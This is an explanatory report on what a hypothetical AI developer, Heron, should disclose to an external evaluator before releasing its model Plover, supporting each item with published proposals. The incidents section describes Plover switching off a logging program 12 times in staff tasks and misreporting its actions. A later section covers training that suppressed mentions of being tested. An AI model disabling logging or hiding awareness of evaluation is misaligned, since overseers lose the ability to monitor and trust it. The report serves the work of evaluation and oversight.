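| Item | What Heron tells the evaluator | When |
|---|---|---|
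| Release conditions | Plover must misreport fewer than 1% of its actions, with the whole 95% confidence interval below 1%, and Heron may try at most three versions. Experts must fail to get complete instructions for a known biological weapon past the safeguards in 200 hours of attempts. | Before testing |
| Intended safeguards | Heron has trained Plover to refuse weapons questions, and a classifier blocks those it might answer. The evaluator can turn the classifier off. | Before testing |
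| Differences between versions | The evaluator has version 2. Customers will get version 3, which has had another week of training and can search the internet. | Before testing, with any change reported within a day |
| Known incidents | In 60,000 tasks for Heron's staff, Plover switched off a logging program 12 times. Heron supplies the transcripts. | Before testing |
| Internal scores | Version 1 misreported 1.6% of 10,000 actions and version 2 misreported 0.7%. | After the evaluator files its first results |
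| Training that could hide abilities | For two weeks, Heron penalised Plover for mentioning tests in its chain of thought. Heron supplies a copy of the model from before this training. | Before testing |
| Date of the decision | Heron's leadership will decide on 1 September and needs final results by 25 August. | Before testing |

OpenAI's principles come closest to supporting the first item. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that OpenAI wants developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and OpenAI's definition of a safety claim requires that evidence can test it. An evaluator who isn't told the exact release condition might check only 1,000 actions, too few for a rate of 0.7% to meet Heron's strict rule.

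Charnock and colleagues' January paper includes details of safeguards among the information evaluators need, and the Frontier Model Forum treats testing safeguards and testing ability as separate stages. An evaluator who didn't know about Plover's classifier could mistake a blocked question for one Plover can't answer. Being able to turn the classifier off lets the evaluator measure both what Plover can answer and what the classifier blocks.

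A finding about version 2 may be wrong about version 3. For example, a model that can search the internet might find a laboratory method that version 2 didn't know. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse in this situation. Heron should give the evaluator version 3 as soon as it exists, with at least a few days to repeat the most important tests. Otherwise customers may read a favourable report about a model they can't use, as could have happened with GPT-4 in 2023.

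Plover switched off the logging program about once in every 5,000 tasks. An evaluator who ran 500 similar tasks would have about a 10% chance of seeing this. With the transcripts, the evaluator can recreate the situation and find out whether Plover understood what it was doing. METR's July 2026 proposal for investigating incidents supports this item. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the model involved and to learn which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed and whether it tried to deceive people.

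Heron's internal scores let the evaluator notice conflicting results. If the evaluator found a rate of 3% where Heron had found 0.7%, one of them might have a faulty test, or Plover might behave differently in each set-up. The scores also show that version 1 failed, so Heron can't present its best result as its only one. Charnock and colleagues support sharing them. METR (2025) mentions STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. STREAM so far covers chemical and biological weapons. Heron holds back the scores at first because an evaluator who expects 0.7% may look harder for mistakes after getting 3% than after getting 0.6%.

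Heron would probably least like to share the penalty in training. An evaluator who didn't know about it could take Plover's silence about being tested as a sign that it hadn't noticed. The earlier copy gives the evaluator something to compare with version 2. If the earlier copy mentioned tests in 30% of runs and version 2 did so in 4%, the training would be a likely explanation, and the evaluator should give less weight to version 2's good behaviour. METR's October proposal covers this directly with a question about training that suppresses evidence, and Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to ask whether training rewards deception.

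The date determines which tests are worth starting. An evaluator who thinks the decision is in October might begin a six-week laboratory study and have nothing to report on 1 September. In their January paper, Charnock and colleagues favour longer testing periods because they let evaluators design new tests and repeat them. The longest periods they describe last more than 20 business days. Heron's schedule comes close to that, but evaluators could still lose most of the last week when version 3 arrives. Heron should therefore also state in the briefing whether it will postpone the decision if the evaluator needs more time.
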